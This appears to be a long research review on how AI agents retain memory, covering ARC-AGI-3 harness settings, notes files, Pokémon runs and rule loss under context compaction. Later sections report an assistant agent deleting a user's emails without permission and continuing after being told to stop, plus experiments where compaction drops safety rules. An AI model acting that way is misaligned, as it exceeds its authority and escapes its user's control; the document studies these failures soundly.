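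ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing an inner learner. Each game is a task instance whose hidden features are its rules, and the model's weights stay fixed while it plays. Exploration uses up actions, so an agent that finds a rule on level 1 and still remembers it on level 4 scores better than one that must rediscover it. The board changes with each level, so only a general lesson helps, whereas LaMer's agents replayed the same board after a failure and could succeed with a corrected list of moves.

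The score also depends on planning and on reading the board correctly, so a low score does not prove that a model failed to learn. A high score could come partly from the weights if a developer trained the model on many similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because one Gemini model used the benchmarks' colour code without seeing it in the prompt. The foundation therefore keeps most of the games secret. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test companies' models, and 55 more for its competition.

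In spring 2026 two of the leading models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also examined 160 recorded runs, mostly with the help of AI tools. In one game Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus carried over its false belief, turned it into a rule that it should click on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

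GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. In a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on any theory. ARC Prize said the model had failed to compress what it had seen. OpenAI later found another possible cause in the harness.

### What the harness removed

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done poorly in the official test, and the company wanted to know why.

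Before each action, a reasoning model works out what to do in private text, then writes a visible reply containing the action and perhaps a short comment. The official harness kept the boards and the visible replies but deleted the private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model discovers that one key rotates a bucket and another pours from it, so the bucket has to face the target first. If its reply contains only "rotate", the next turn begins with a record of the rotation but not the reason for it, and the model has to work out the plan again from the boards.

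The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the context could hold no more than 42 boards. Some later levels take a human about 50 actions. As with the short contexts in Laskin's grid rooms, the model could lose a discovery, along with the evidence it needed to make it again, before it finished the same level.

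OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning in the conversation from turn to turn, which it calls retained reasoning, and replaced truncation with compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI reports that Sol spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

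The like-for-like comparison is 13.3 with 38.3 per cent, a factor of 2.9, but some news reports used a different starting point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 with an official score of 7.8, which would make the gain almost fivefold instead of the threefold OpenAI claimed. OpenAI's post also mentions the 7.8, but as Sol's score on the official benchmark. The foundation's rules keep results on the public games off its official leaderboard, so the 7.8 must come from the semi-private games and can't be compared directly with the 38.3, which comes from the public ones. Correcting for the difference is hard because the foundation described the public games as the easier set in April, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

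The same problem affects the claim that Sol had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in the official test. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that it was fair to use general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He accepted the use of different settings for different companies' models, even though this could make comparisons uneven, as long as testers reported the settings and costs. By September, ARC Prize was publishing two scores for some models.

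### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It keeps the boards and the model's visible replies, prompts the model to include in those replies anything it may need later, and drops the oldest turns when the context is full. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features a company built for its own model. For OpenAI's models, these are compaction and retained reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read.

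In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent under the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. The full results allow a fairer comparison, because these two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

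| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than the Standard harness at every level of effort. Its runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well with little thinking as with a lot. Under the Standard harness, more thinking usually helped, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions can work them out again each turn.

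One pair of scores does not fit this. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. With private reasoning turned off, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it would do some of that reasoning in private, and the harness would delete it. ARC Prize does not offer this explanation. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference could also be partly chance.

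#### Astra's notation

The Standard harness has one advantage for researchers, which is that they can read what the model chose to remember. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand of its own, closer to algebra than to sentences. In one game the player lengthens and shortens coloured bars by clicking on controls. Astra named each bar by the number of its colour and wrote a three-step plan as

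`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

For the same game it recorded what some of the controls did:

`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

The first entry probably means that clicking column 39, row 4 shortens the bar of colour 9. A third note, from another game, tracked a character, which on turn 5 was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

These notes are attempts at a sufficient statistic, like the four counts in the two-armed bandit. The list of controls seems especially useful because the board may not show what a control does, and the model then has to use an action to find out. The model can usually find an object again by looking, since it sees the current board on every turn. A 40-character line about a control saves the model from testing it again, as long as the model keeps copying the line into new replies. If the model stops, the line eventually drops out of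 the context with the old turns.

Opus 5 had also written algebraic notes in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, but ARC Prize thought Astra's were unusually precise and dense. Even with good notes, Astra did worse than it did with the Provider Adapter, which kept most of its memory in a form that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

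### Whether memory caused the gains

Better memory cannot explain all the recent progress on the benchmark. Under ARC Prize's minimal harness, scores rose from 0.18 to 30.16 per cent between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and from 0.43 to 62.7 per cent between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Astra. ARC Prize's instructions about notes seem to have become more explicit over the same period. In April the prompt only told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. But an extra sentence is unlikely to account for gains this large, so most of the improvement probably came from the models, which may partly have become better at deciding what is worth writing down.

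The case for memory is much stronger when the same model is tested under two harnesses, but OpenAI's experiment leaves several questions open. OpenAI changed two settings at once and published only one pair of scores, which shows their combined effect. It was also testing its own product after a disappointing result. ARC Prize's results for Astra address part of that concern, because an outside tester found a large gain from the same two features on games that OpenAI could not study in advance. However, ARC Prize also changed both features together.

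#### Separating the two settings

In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026), a researcher at Microsoft, tested what caused the gap. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games and changed the harness one component at a time. The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differed by 63 points, and the table shows how much of that difference each arrangement recovered.

| What happens to old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning retained | Share of the gap recovered |
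|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard harness) | yes | no | 0% |
| Summarized | no | no | 43% |
| Summarized | yes | no | 86% |
| Summarized (Provider Adapter) | no | yes | 100% |

Replacing truncation with a summary alone recovered 86 per cent of the gap, or about 54 points. Without the invitation to take notes, a summary recovered only 43 per cent, and adding retained reasoning recovered the other 57 per cent. Notes and retained reasoning may have much the same effect, because both preserve the model's conclusions, which the summary can then keep when old turns are removed. But none of the four arrangements combined notes with retained reasoning, so the results do not show how much retained reasoning would add for a model that already takes notes.

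The evidence is thin because each arrangement had one run per game, and the estimate for retained reasoning depends on a single run. Lencevicius also discloses that he changed the length of the summaries in two arrangements after fixing his plan. Astra's results agree with this evidence, however. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still added 61.5 points. If the setting does what its name suggests, most of that gain came from compaction or some other feature of the conversation format.

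In a separate experiment, Lencevicius found that truncation did harm when the agent could not look up a fact it had lost. The experiment used short artificial tasks in which the agent learned a fact early and needed it later, after a 24,000-token window would have dropped it. In one version the agent could look the fact up again, and in the other it could not. With the full history, OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 episodes of each version. With the truncated window, it succeeded in all 200 when it could look the fact up, but in only 15 when it could not, which is close to chance. Inviting it to take notes raised the 15 to 57. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, showed the same contrast, with 200 successes when it could look the fact up and none when it could not.

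The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game fall between these two cases. An agent that has forgotten what a key does can usually press it again, but the extra action lowers its score. The agent may have no way to relearn something it saw only once, such as why an earlier level ended in a win.

#### Memory in the form the model trained with

OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the official harness both shrank Sol's memory and put the model in a situation its training had not prepared it for. A model that has always had access to its earlier reasoning does not need to learn to copy conclusions into its replies. Some of the 25-point gain may therefore come from restoring features the model had learned to rely on, and a model trained without them might have lost less under the official harness.

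The gain is still real, but we cannot tell from the scores how much language models in general would gain from retained reasoning. In the experiments with AdA and with compressed histories, networks made good use of memory only in the range their training covered, and the same could be true of the form that memory takes. Gemini's result with plain notes and summaries suggests that a company's own format is not essential, at least for Gemini.

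Compaction also shortens the context. Under truncation, the window is nearly full for much of a long game, which OpenAI notes can slightly impair performance. A model might therefore do better after compaction partly because its context contains less old material. None of these experiments separates this effect from the benefit of remembering more.

#### A fuller record, and changes that add no memory

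*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a fuller record helps. Its coding agents had a log of every board, action and outcome in the current game, which they could search with ordinary programming tools. In the comparison runs, the same models had the same tools and a context of about 250,000 tokens, and could save their own notes, but had no log. On the public games, with at most 500 actions per game, the log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 points. The improvement was clearest in games where the current board did not reveal the rules, as one would expect if memory was the cause.

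With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2 per cent. This is not directly comparable with its 0.43 per cent in the spring test, which used different games and tools, but it suggests that the spring score greatly understated what the model could learn from a game. The model may have reopened settled questions partly because the harness kept deleting its answers.

Some changes raise scores without giving the agent any new information. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction so that a coding agent would stop and report when it was in difficulty. A small program then continued the same conversation with a reminder of the goal. Scores on the public games rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 points across four combinations of model and effort. In another test, a script reset lost games using a rule that the agent had already read, which closed 34 to 60 per cent of the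 gap between its score and that of an agent built for ARC-AGI-3. The changes also increased computation, which may explain part of the gain. Most harnesses differ in more than their memory, so the whole difference between their scores cannot be credited to memory.

If memory explains the Provider Adapter's advantage, that advantage should grow over a game, because later levels draw on more earlier discoveries. Lencevicius found that it was larger on later levels, both in his own runs and in those ARC Prize has published. But he warns that this mostly reflects where the runs stopped, and that a constant advantage on every level could produce the same pattern.

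### Opus 5 and the claims of 100 per cent

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.16 per cent for Opus 5 at high reasoning effort. The testers tried only this effort setting on this benchmark because they had little time. Within weeks, other groups reported close to 100 per cent with the same model.

NVIDIA connected Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had built for optimizing software. AVO keeps earlier results and reasoning in a persistent memory, and a supervising program steps in when the agent stops making progress. NVIDIA reports that the system finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions and scored 100.00. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with an open-source toolkit and a setup based on the log of Fox and colleagues. *VISTA* (2026) describes a third system, which scored 100.00 with Opus 5 and 99.00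 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

All three results come from the 25 public games, while the 30.16 score comes from the semi-private ones. The groups ran the tests themselves, and ARC Prize does not normally verify such claims. NVIDIA says it used the official scoring system, which confirms how the score was calculated but not how well the agent would do on games its designers could not study. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, so a perfect score on them does not by itself demonstrate learning. There is no sign that any of these groups replayed human moves.

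We can compare results on the same games by counting how many were finished. When ARC Prize published its results for Opus 5, all the models it had tested had together finished six of the 25 public games, and Opus 5 was the first to finish five of those six. The new systems finished all 25. So the harness probably made a very large difference, even if "from 30 to 100" is not a valid measure of it.

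NVIDIA states that its experiment does not isolate how much memory contributed to the difference. Its system, AVO, also had a supervisor, a different reasoning setting and its own way of running the agent. NVIDIA suggests that memory may be one reason AVO needed 12 per cent fewer actions than VISTA, but the two systems differ in many other ways. For example, VISTA's main version sends the model pictures of the board, while AVO sends text.

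The Strands system relies most visibly on memory outside the context. Its published code creates a new agent each time it needs a plan, without the conversation that led to the previous plan. The new agent has to get its knowledge of the game from its instructions and the files in its workspace, including the log of boards and moves. Over the 25 games the agents wrote 734 scripts, and Strands Agents describes this as the model managing its own context.

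A log keeps the evidence, but the agent still has to draw the right lesson from it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed what another coding agent did with its notes, scripts and log. The agent mostly kept general rules and dropped details that belonged to one level. Its most damaging mistake was to carry a fixed number from an old script into a task where it no longer applied. When the agent found the error, it replaced the number with a variable. It never discarded the log, so if it dropped a correct belief by mistake, it only had to derive the belief again.

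## Notes files and memory tools

Few agents have a complete log to consult when a belief turns out to be wrong. Most keep notes instead, which contain only the information the model selected. Notes are short, so rereading them takes little compute, but several steps must succeed before a lesson changes the agent's behavior.

### How a note carries a lesson

Take the coding agent again, whose payment program has two tests that write to the same temporary file. For a note to change how the agent runs those tests next week, four things have to happen:

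1. The agent has to notice the lesson. It may simply rerun the failing tests until they pass and carry on, in which case it has nothing to write.
2. It has to write the lesson correctly. "The tests are unreliable, so ignore occasional failures" fits everything the agent has seen, but a later session that follows this advice will ignore real bugs too.
3. It has to read the note at the right time. The agent might open its notes at the start of a session and run the tests five hours later, after compaction has removed the note from its context. Or the note could be in one of thirty files, under a name that doesn't suggest tests.
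4. It has to act on the note. The project's own instructions may give a command that runs all the tests at once, and the agent may use that command with the note in plain view.

If each of the four steps independently succeeds nine times in ten, the whole process succeeds about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The agent notices and writes down the lesson once, but it has to read and act on it every time it needs the tests. Failing to read the note therefore affects one session, while writing it incorrectly affects every session until someone corrects the file.

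Harnesses differ in which steps they leave to the model. LaMer puts its trained reflections straight into the context of the next attempt, so its agent never has to decide to read them. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model writes notes in its own replies and has to keep copying them forward. When Lencevicius invited a small OpenAI model to take notes, the model still failed in most runs, so at least one step must have gone wrong.

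### Claude's notes on Pokémon

In February 2025 Anthropic published results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a close relative of the game that Gemini finished. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), images of the screen, functions for pressing buttons and "basic memory" let the model play for tens of thousands of interactions, far more than its context could hold. In the first live stream, according to the blogger michaelyliu6 in *Claude Plays Pokemon*, the harness summarized the history after a set number of turns and kept a knowledge base alongside the summary. The harness has changed since then.

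The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), a summary of a post by Anthropic, reports that Claude's notes held maps, achievements, combat strategies and running tallies. One tally recorded that Claude had been training on Route 1 for 1,234 steps and that its Pikachu had gained 8 levels toward a target of 10. After a context reset, Claude read the notes and continued. Like the four counts in the bandit problem, the tally reduces a long history to the few numbers needed for the next decision. It records progress but contains no lessons about how to play.

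Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had mostly copied down what characters in the game told it, and two of its files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had ten files, sorted into directories, and had won three badges, which a player gets for beating the game's bosses. One of its files held lessons from its own failures:

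- Knock out a Bellsprout quickly with the attack Bite, before it can put your Pokémon to sleep.
- The bag holds at most 20 items, so throw some away before entering a dungeon.
- In mazes of spinning tiles, different entrances lead to different places, so try them all.
- One basement wall is solid from column 9 to column 28, confirmed at step 14,557.

Most of these notes link a situation to an action, and the last one rules an action out. That note also records when Claude established the fact, which makes it more useful than the bandit player's bare note "A is better".

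Opus 4.6 is also stronger than the older model in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much its notes contributed. Good notes may also partly result from progress, since a model that never reaches a maze cannot write notes about it. Giving Opus's files to the older model, or taking them away from Opus, would help show how much the notes themselves contribute.

Claude's later Pokémon runs have the same problem. Claude 3.0 Sonnet failed to leave the house where the game begins, while 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, Opus 4.5 was stuck in a single building 48,000 steps into its run. Claude finished *Pokémon Red* after more than a year of trials and new models. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes this to gradual gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, along with tools such as saved screenshots. But the harness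 changed fairly often during that time, and *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* says the game takes too long and costs too much to be a rigorous benchmark. A later model, Fable 5, finished *Pokémon FireRed* with what Anthropic called a "minimal, vision-only harness", according to Strands Agents.

Notes on a famous game can also contain things that the model never learned by playing. *The Brave Wanderer*, by qingze, reports that in one run of *FireRed*, Fable 5 wrote down an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. The note was correct, but qingze attributes it to walkthroughs the model had memorized, not to learning during the run. To remove this advantage, qingze ran the same model and harness for 2,000 turns on an obscure fan-made Pokémon game.

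### False and outdated notes

Notes that rule something out are especially risky, because an agent that trusts a false one may never see the evidence against it, so the damage could last. Anthropic's extracts from Opus 4.6 all look like good advice, but suppose Claude misread the screen and the wall in one of them has an opening at column 20. If Claude trusts the note, it never goes there to find the opening. A false note about Bellsprout would be easier to correct, because Claude would use Bite in the next such fight and see it fail. A bandit player who gives up on an arm after two unlucky pulls likewise never finds out whether the arm was good.

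An invented example shows when a check is worthwhile. Suppose 2 per cent of such notes are wrong, a wrong one costs 200 steps, and checking the wall takes 5. Trusting the note costs 0.02 × 200 = 4 steps on average, so Claude should not bother to check. Now suppose that Claude has searched the whole floor without finding a way on. If the note is wrong, a search fails like this 90 per cent of the time, and if the note is right, only 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the note is wrong is now

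(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

Trusting the note would now waste about 31 steps on average, so a 5-step check is well worth doing. An agent that is stuck should trust its notes less, and it can judge them better if each note includes the evidence behind it.

The documented cases come from other agents. The ARC-AGI-3 agent that reused an outdated number still had a log it could check, but Gemini had only summaries of earlier events when it was searching for the Tea. If a harness saves the full context to disk before compaction, the agent can check its notes against that copy.

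Some notes are correct when written but become wrong later. Anthropic describes a similar case in its own engineering, where agents running on Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early near the context limit. Compaction did not fix this, so the developers had the harness clear the whole context and start a new agent with a written handoff. Anthropic notes that this works only if the handoff contains enough for the new agent to continue. With Opus 4.5 the early finishing disappeared, and the resets became "dead weight". An agent's notes about its own weaknesses could become outdated in the same way when its developer switches models.

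### What Anthropic's tools do

Anthropic's memory tool supports some of the four steps. When a developer switches it on, Anthropic adds an instruction to the model's prompt to check its memory directory before doing anything else, record its progress as it works, and assume that its context could be reset at any moment. The instruction covers reading at the start of a task, but the model must decide for itself whether to look again five hours later. The model may also miss a lesson near the end of a long file, because the tool displays only the first 16,000 characters unless the model requests more.

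For software projects that take several sessions, Anthropic recommends that the agent use the first session to set up a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any script that starts the project. In every later session, the agent should read these files first and update the log at the end. It should mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end, so that the next session doesn't build on a false note.

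Anthropic also advises developers to delete memory files that haven't been read for a long time. This removes some outdated notes, but it could also remove a lesson about something that happens once a year.

By default, context editing starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and clears all but the three most recent tool results. Anthropic also lets developers clear the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. The developer's program keeps the full history in either case. Removing this kind of reasoning from the context seems to have hurt OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3.

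When a developer combines context editing with the memory tool, the model receives a warning as the context approaches the threshold for clearing. The model can save notes first, but it has to guess what will matter. Reading a notes file is a tool call, so context editing can later clear the note's text from the context unless the developer exempts the memory tool.

The evidence for gains comes from Anthropic's own tests. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29 per cent over the baseline, and that context editing with the memory tool improved it by 39 per cent. Anthropic gives neither the baseline nor the number of tasks. If these are relative gains, an agent that solved 40 per cent of the tasks would solve about 52 per cent with context editing and 56 per cent with both. Most of the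 improvement would then come from removing old material, and the rest from notes. In a separate web search test of 100 turns, context editing cut token use by 84 per cent and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context.

In another test, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a memory folder for BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, and its accuracy rose from 60.4 to 67.2 per cent. All of these tests involve search, where an agent mainly needs to remember what it has found, so they are weak evidence that notes can help an agent apply a lesson from one task to the next.

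### Turning many runs into lessons

As an agent's notes grow, somebody or something has to decide which ones to keep and which to show the model. Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, studied this with Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance whose weights they kept fixed. (To decoct something is to boil it down.)

The model attempted each practice problem four times, and the researchers discarded the problems on which it never earned any reward. For each remaining problem, the model read its attempts and their scores and wrote one lesson, with a description of the type of task, a step-by-step strategy and a list of mistakes to avoid. When the model faced a new problem, a second network compared the problem's text with the text of the practice problems, and the program put the lessons from the most similar ones into the context,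 eight for mathematics and four for the other tasks. In the version with raw experience, the program supplied one complete successful attempt at each similar problem instead of a lesson.

| Task | Practice items | Test items | Better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14,116 | 260 | raw attempts, slightly |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 3,930 | 200 | lessons |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 1,794 | 500 | lessons |

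Both kinds of memory were much better than none. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to what raw attempts contain. A mathematics solution is mostly useful reasoning, while an attempt at shopping or programming is full of web pages, file contents and false starts. Adding more raw attempts to the context sometimes lowered performance, whereas lessons did well with far fewer tokens.

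The comparison favours lessons in one respect, because the model wrote each lesson from all four attempts, including the failures, while a raw memory contained only one success. Some of the lessons' advantage may therefore come from knowing what had gone wrong. In the software tests, the practice and test problems also came from the same 12 projects, and the model was told to include file paths and test commands in its lessons. Those lessons could have helped partly by recording facts about the projects.

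#### Merging and choosing lessons

To shrink the collection, Shen and colleagues represented each lesson as a list of numbers that combined the meanings of the problem and the lesson. A standard algorithm then grouped similar lessons, and the program kept only the lesson nearest the centre of each group. It did not combine lessons into better ones. A medium-sized collection worked better than the full one, but a very small one had lost too much information.

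More lessons can do harm because the most similar ones are often similar to each other, and four versions of the same advice are hardly better than one. The researchers scored each selection of lessons by

Q = relevance + λ · diversity

Relevance is the average similarity between the lessons and the new problem. Diversity is the negative of the average similarity among the lessons. Q predicted improvement best with λ at about 0.6, but the correlation was only 0.25, so Q accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in improvement. Another version sorted the lessons into a tree of topics and let the model choose from several branches. This helped with shopping but brought no clear gain in mathematics.

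The paper also contains a theorem about why a good context saves work. Let H be the model's uncertainty about its own output for a given problem, I the amount by which the context reduces that uncertainty, and h the minimum average uncertainty per token. Then

expected length of output ≤ (H − I) / h

On mathematics problems, relevant lessons reduced the agent's uncertainty by 172.2 on average, and randomly chosen ones reduced it by 97.2. However, the theorem covers output length but not correctness. A false note that an agent follows without hesitation also reduces its uncertainty and shortens its output.

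#### Can accumulated notes make an agent worse?

In these experiments, agents did worse with the full collection of notes than with a reduced one, but still better than with no memory. Jayaram's group found the same pattern with its weakest model. Old notes can therefore reduce the benefit of having notes without eliminating it.

Repeated rewriting is a different danger and is the subject of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. The method of Shen's group avoids it because the model writes each lesson once, directly from the original attempts. When an agent keeps revising its own notes, each new version builds on the previous one, including its mistakes.

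### Rules, facts and dispositions

A note can easily record a fact, such as the size of the bag in Pokémon, or a rule, such as running the tests one at a time. A disposition, such as a video editor's feel for what a client will like, is harder to write down. Patel uses a saxophone comparison to argue that written advice cannot teach this kind of skill, but he did not test the claim.

The closest measurement is the mathematics result of Shen's group, where complete solutions helped slightly more than written strategies. The model may learn something from the many small choices that a solution contains and a strategy leaves out. But written strategies helped more on the other two tasks.

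In sentence-labelling tests by Hu's group, GPT-4o-mini also did far better with the examples in its context than with the facts that Mem0 had saved. This is not a fair test of notes, because Mem0 is meant to save facts about a user rather than a rule for each label.

A model may also be unable to say what it has learned. Anthropic has suggested that English might not be able to describe why a model behaves as it does, and its research found that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of their written reasoning. A model that cannot report what changed its behaviour cannot record it in a note. Anthropic was writing about the reasoning a model produces before it answers, so applying this to notes is an inference.

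Notes can also contain examples instead of descriptions. When Patel rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions improved for the rest of the session. The model could have saved those paragraphs, before and after his changes, and read them at the start of the next session. If reading them had the same effect, the notes would have preserved the disposition without describing it. This becomes harder when a disposition depends on thousands of examples, because the agent has to fit them into its context again or choose a few that represent the rest. A good test would let a model learn one person's taste from feedback, then compare new sessions that start with the model's own description, a few chosen examples or the complete record.

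Saved examples would also be harder for people to oversee than written rules. An agent could learn that approval is automatic from thirty saved exchanges in which approval came within a second, and a reviewer would have no single sentence to find and delete.

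## What agents lose when their context is compacted

An agent that keeps notes can save one lesson at a time, soon after learning it. In compaction, a model has to reduce the whole context at once, often from more than 100,000 tokens to a few thousand. Suppose our coding agent has spent five hours on the payment program, and its context contains three things:

- A rule that the user gave at the start, which is to ask a person before changing the payment records.
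- A correction that the user made midway. The agent was editing a file that the build process generates, and the user told it to edit the template instead.
- A skill that the agent acquired itself, which is to run the tests one at a time.

The harness can preserve the rule by keeping the user's first message word for word. The correction is among hundreds of later messages, but the harness can still identify it as a user message. It has no similar label for finding the skill, which the agent pieced together from failed test runs and a few of its own remarks.

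### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, while it was tidying her email. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without asking. It kept going when she told it to stop, and she had to kill its processes on her computer.

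Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost as a result. This is plausible, but it is only her own account. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said yes and admitted violating it. That reply is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction, so an agent that had lost it could have answered the same way. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions another possible cause. Someone suggested that the agent had other instructions to be proactive, and Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some.

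Her rule was only in the chat. The agent also had a notes file, MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent added the rule to that file after the deletions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion.

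In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had left out the instruction (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 per cent).

When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the instruction was not the only problem. In one session printed in the paper, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. One reminder may not be enough to correct an agent that has been given the wrong task.

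The 100 sessions combine 20 random starting points with five ways of saying "continue", so they are not 100 independent tests. The agent also received the "continue" message only after compaction, so the zero does not show how it would have reacted to that message with its full context.

### How often a rule survives

The inbox experiment used a single instruction. For a broader test called CONPACT, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 instructions that govern how an agent works without changing its goal. They inserted each one into 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens from chats, tool use and long online research. They had several models and two simpler programs shorten the histories, then checked whether the instruction was still there. On average, 17 per cent of the instructions survived.

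The share of instructions that survived compaction varied widely. On histories of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent in one setting and 6.7 per cent in another. Keeping only the last five turns preserved essentially none, because the instruction came at the beginning of the history. Marking the instruction as important helped somewhat, raising survival from 24.4 to 38.3 per cent with the best open summarizer on tool-use histories.

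Some of these histories were artificial. Each chat joined 128 conversations on average, and a summarizer might treat an instruction from the first one as no longer in force, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". But the researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, using the records of agents that had worked on those requests, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints.

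A smaller share of instructions survives compaction when the history is longer. With tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, up to about 90 per cent survived. The summaries stayed about the same length as the histories grew, so each part of a longer history had less room. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly with four open models in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*. As the input grew from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from 981 to 3,015 tokens. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one barely changed its length. Ten summaries of the same text also tended to differ more when the text was long, so chance may partly determine whether a particular rule survives.

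#### Repeated compaction

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to rules over long runs with many compactions, using OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. One of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, asks an agent to write a program that behaves like an existing one. The agent can run the existing program but cannot read its source code. Three rules forbid it to copy that program, use the internet, or submit anything but an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first message, and in this set-up the summary replaces that message too.

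Although the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, an average of 0.92 of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.41 after the fifteenth. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that has been dropped usually cannot be recovered.

The first compaction lost 31 per cent of the rules. If each later compaction had lost the same share of those remaining, the number left after ten would have been

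3 × 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

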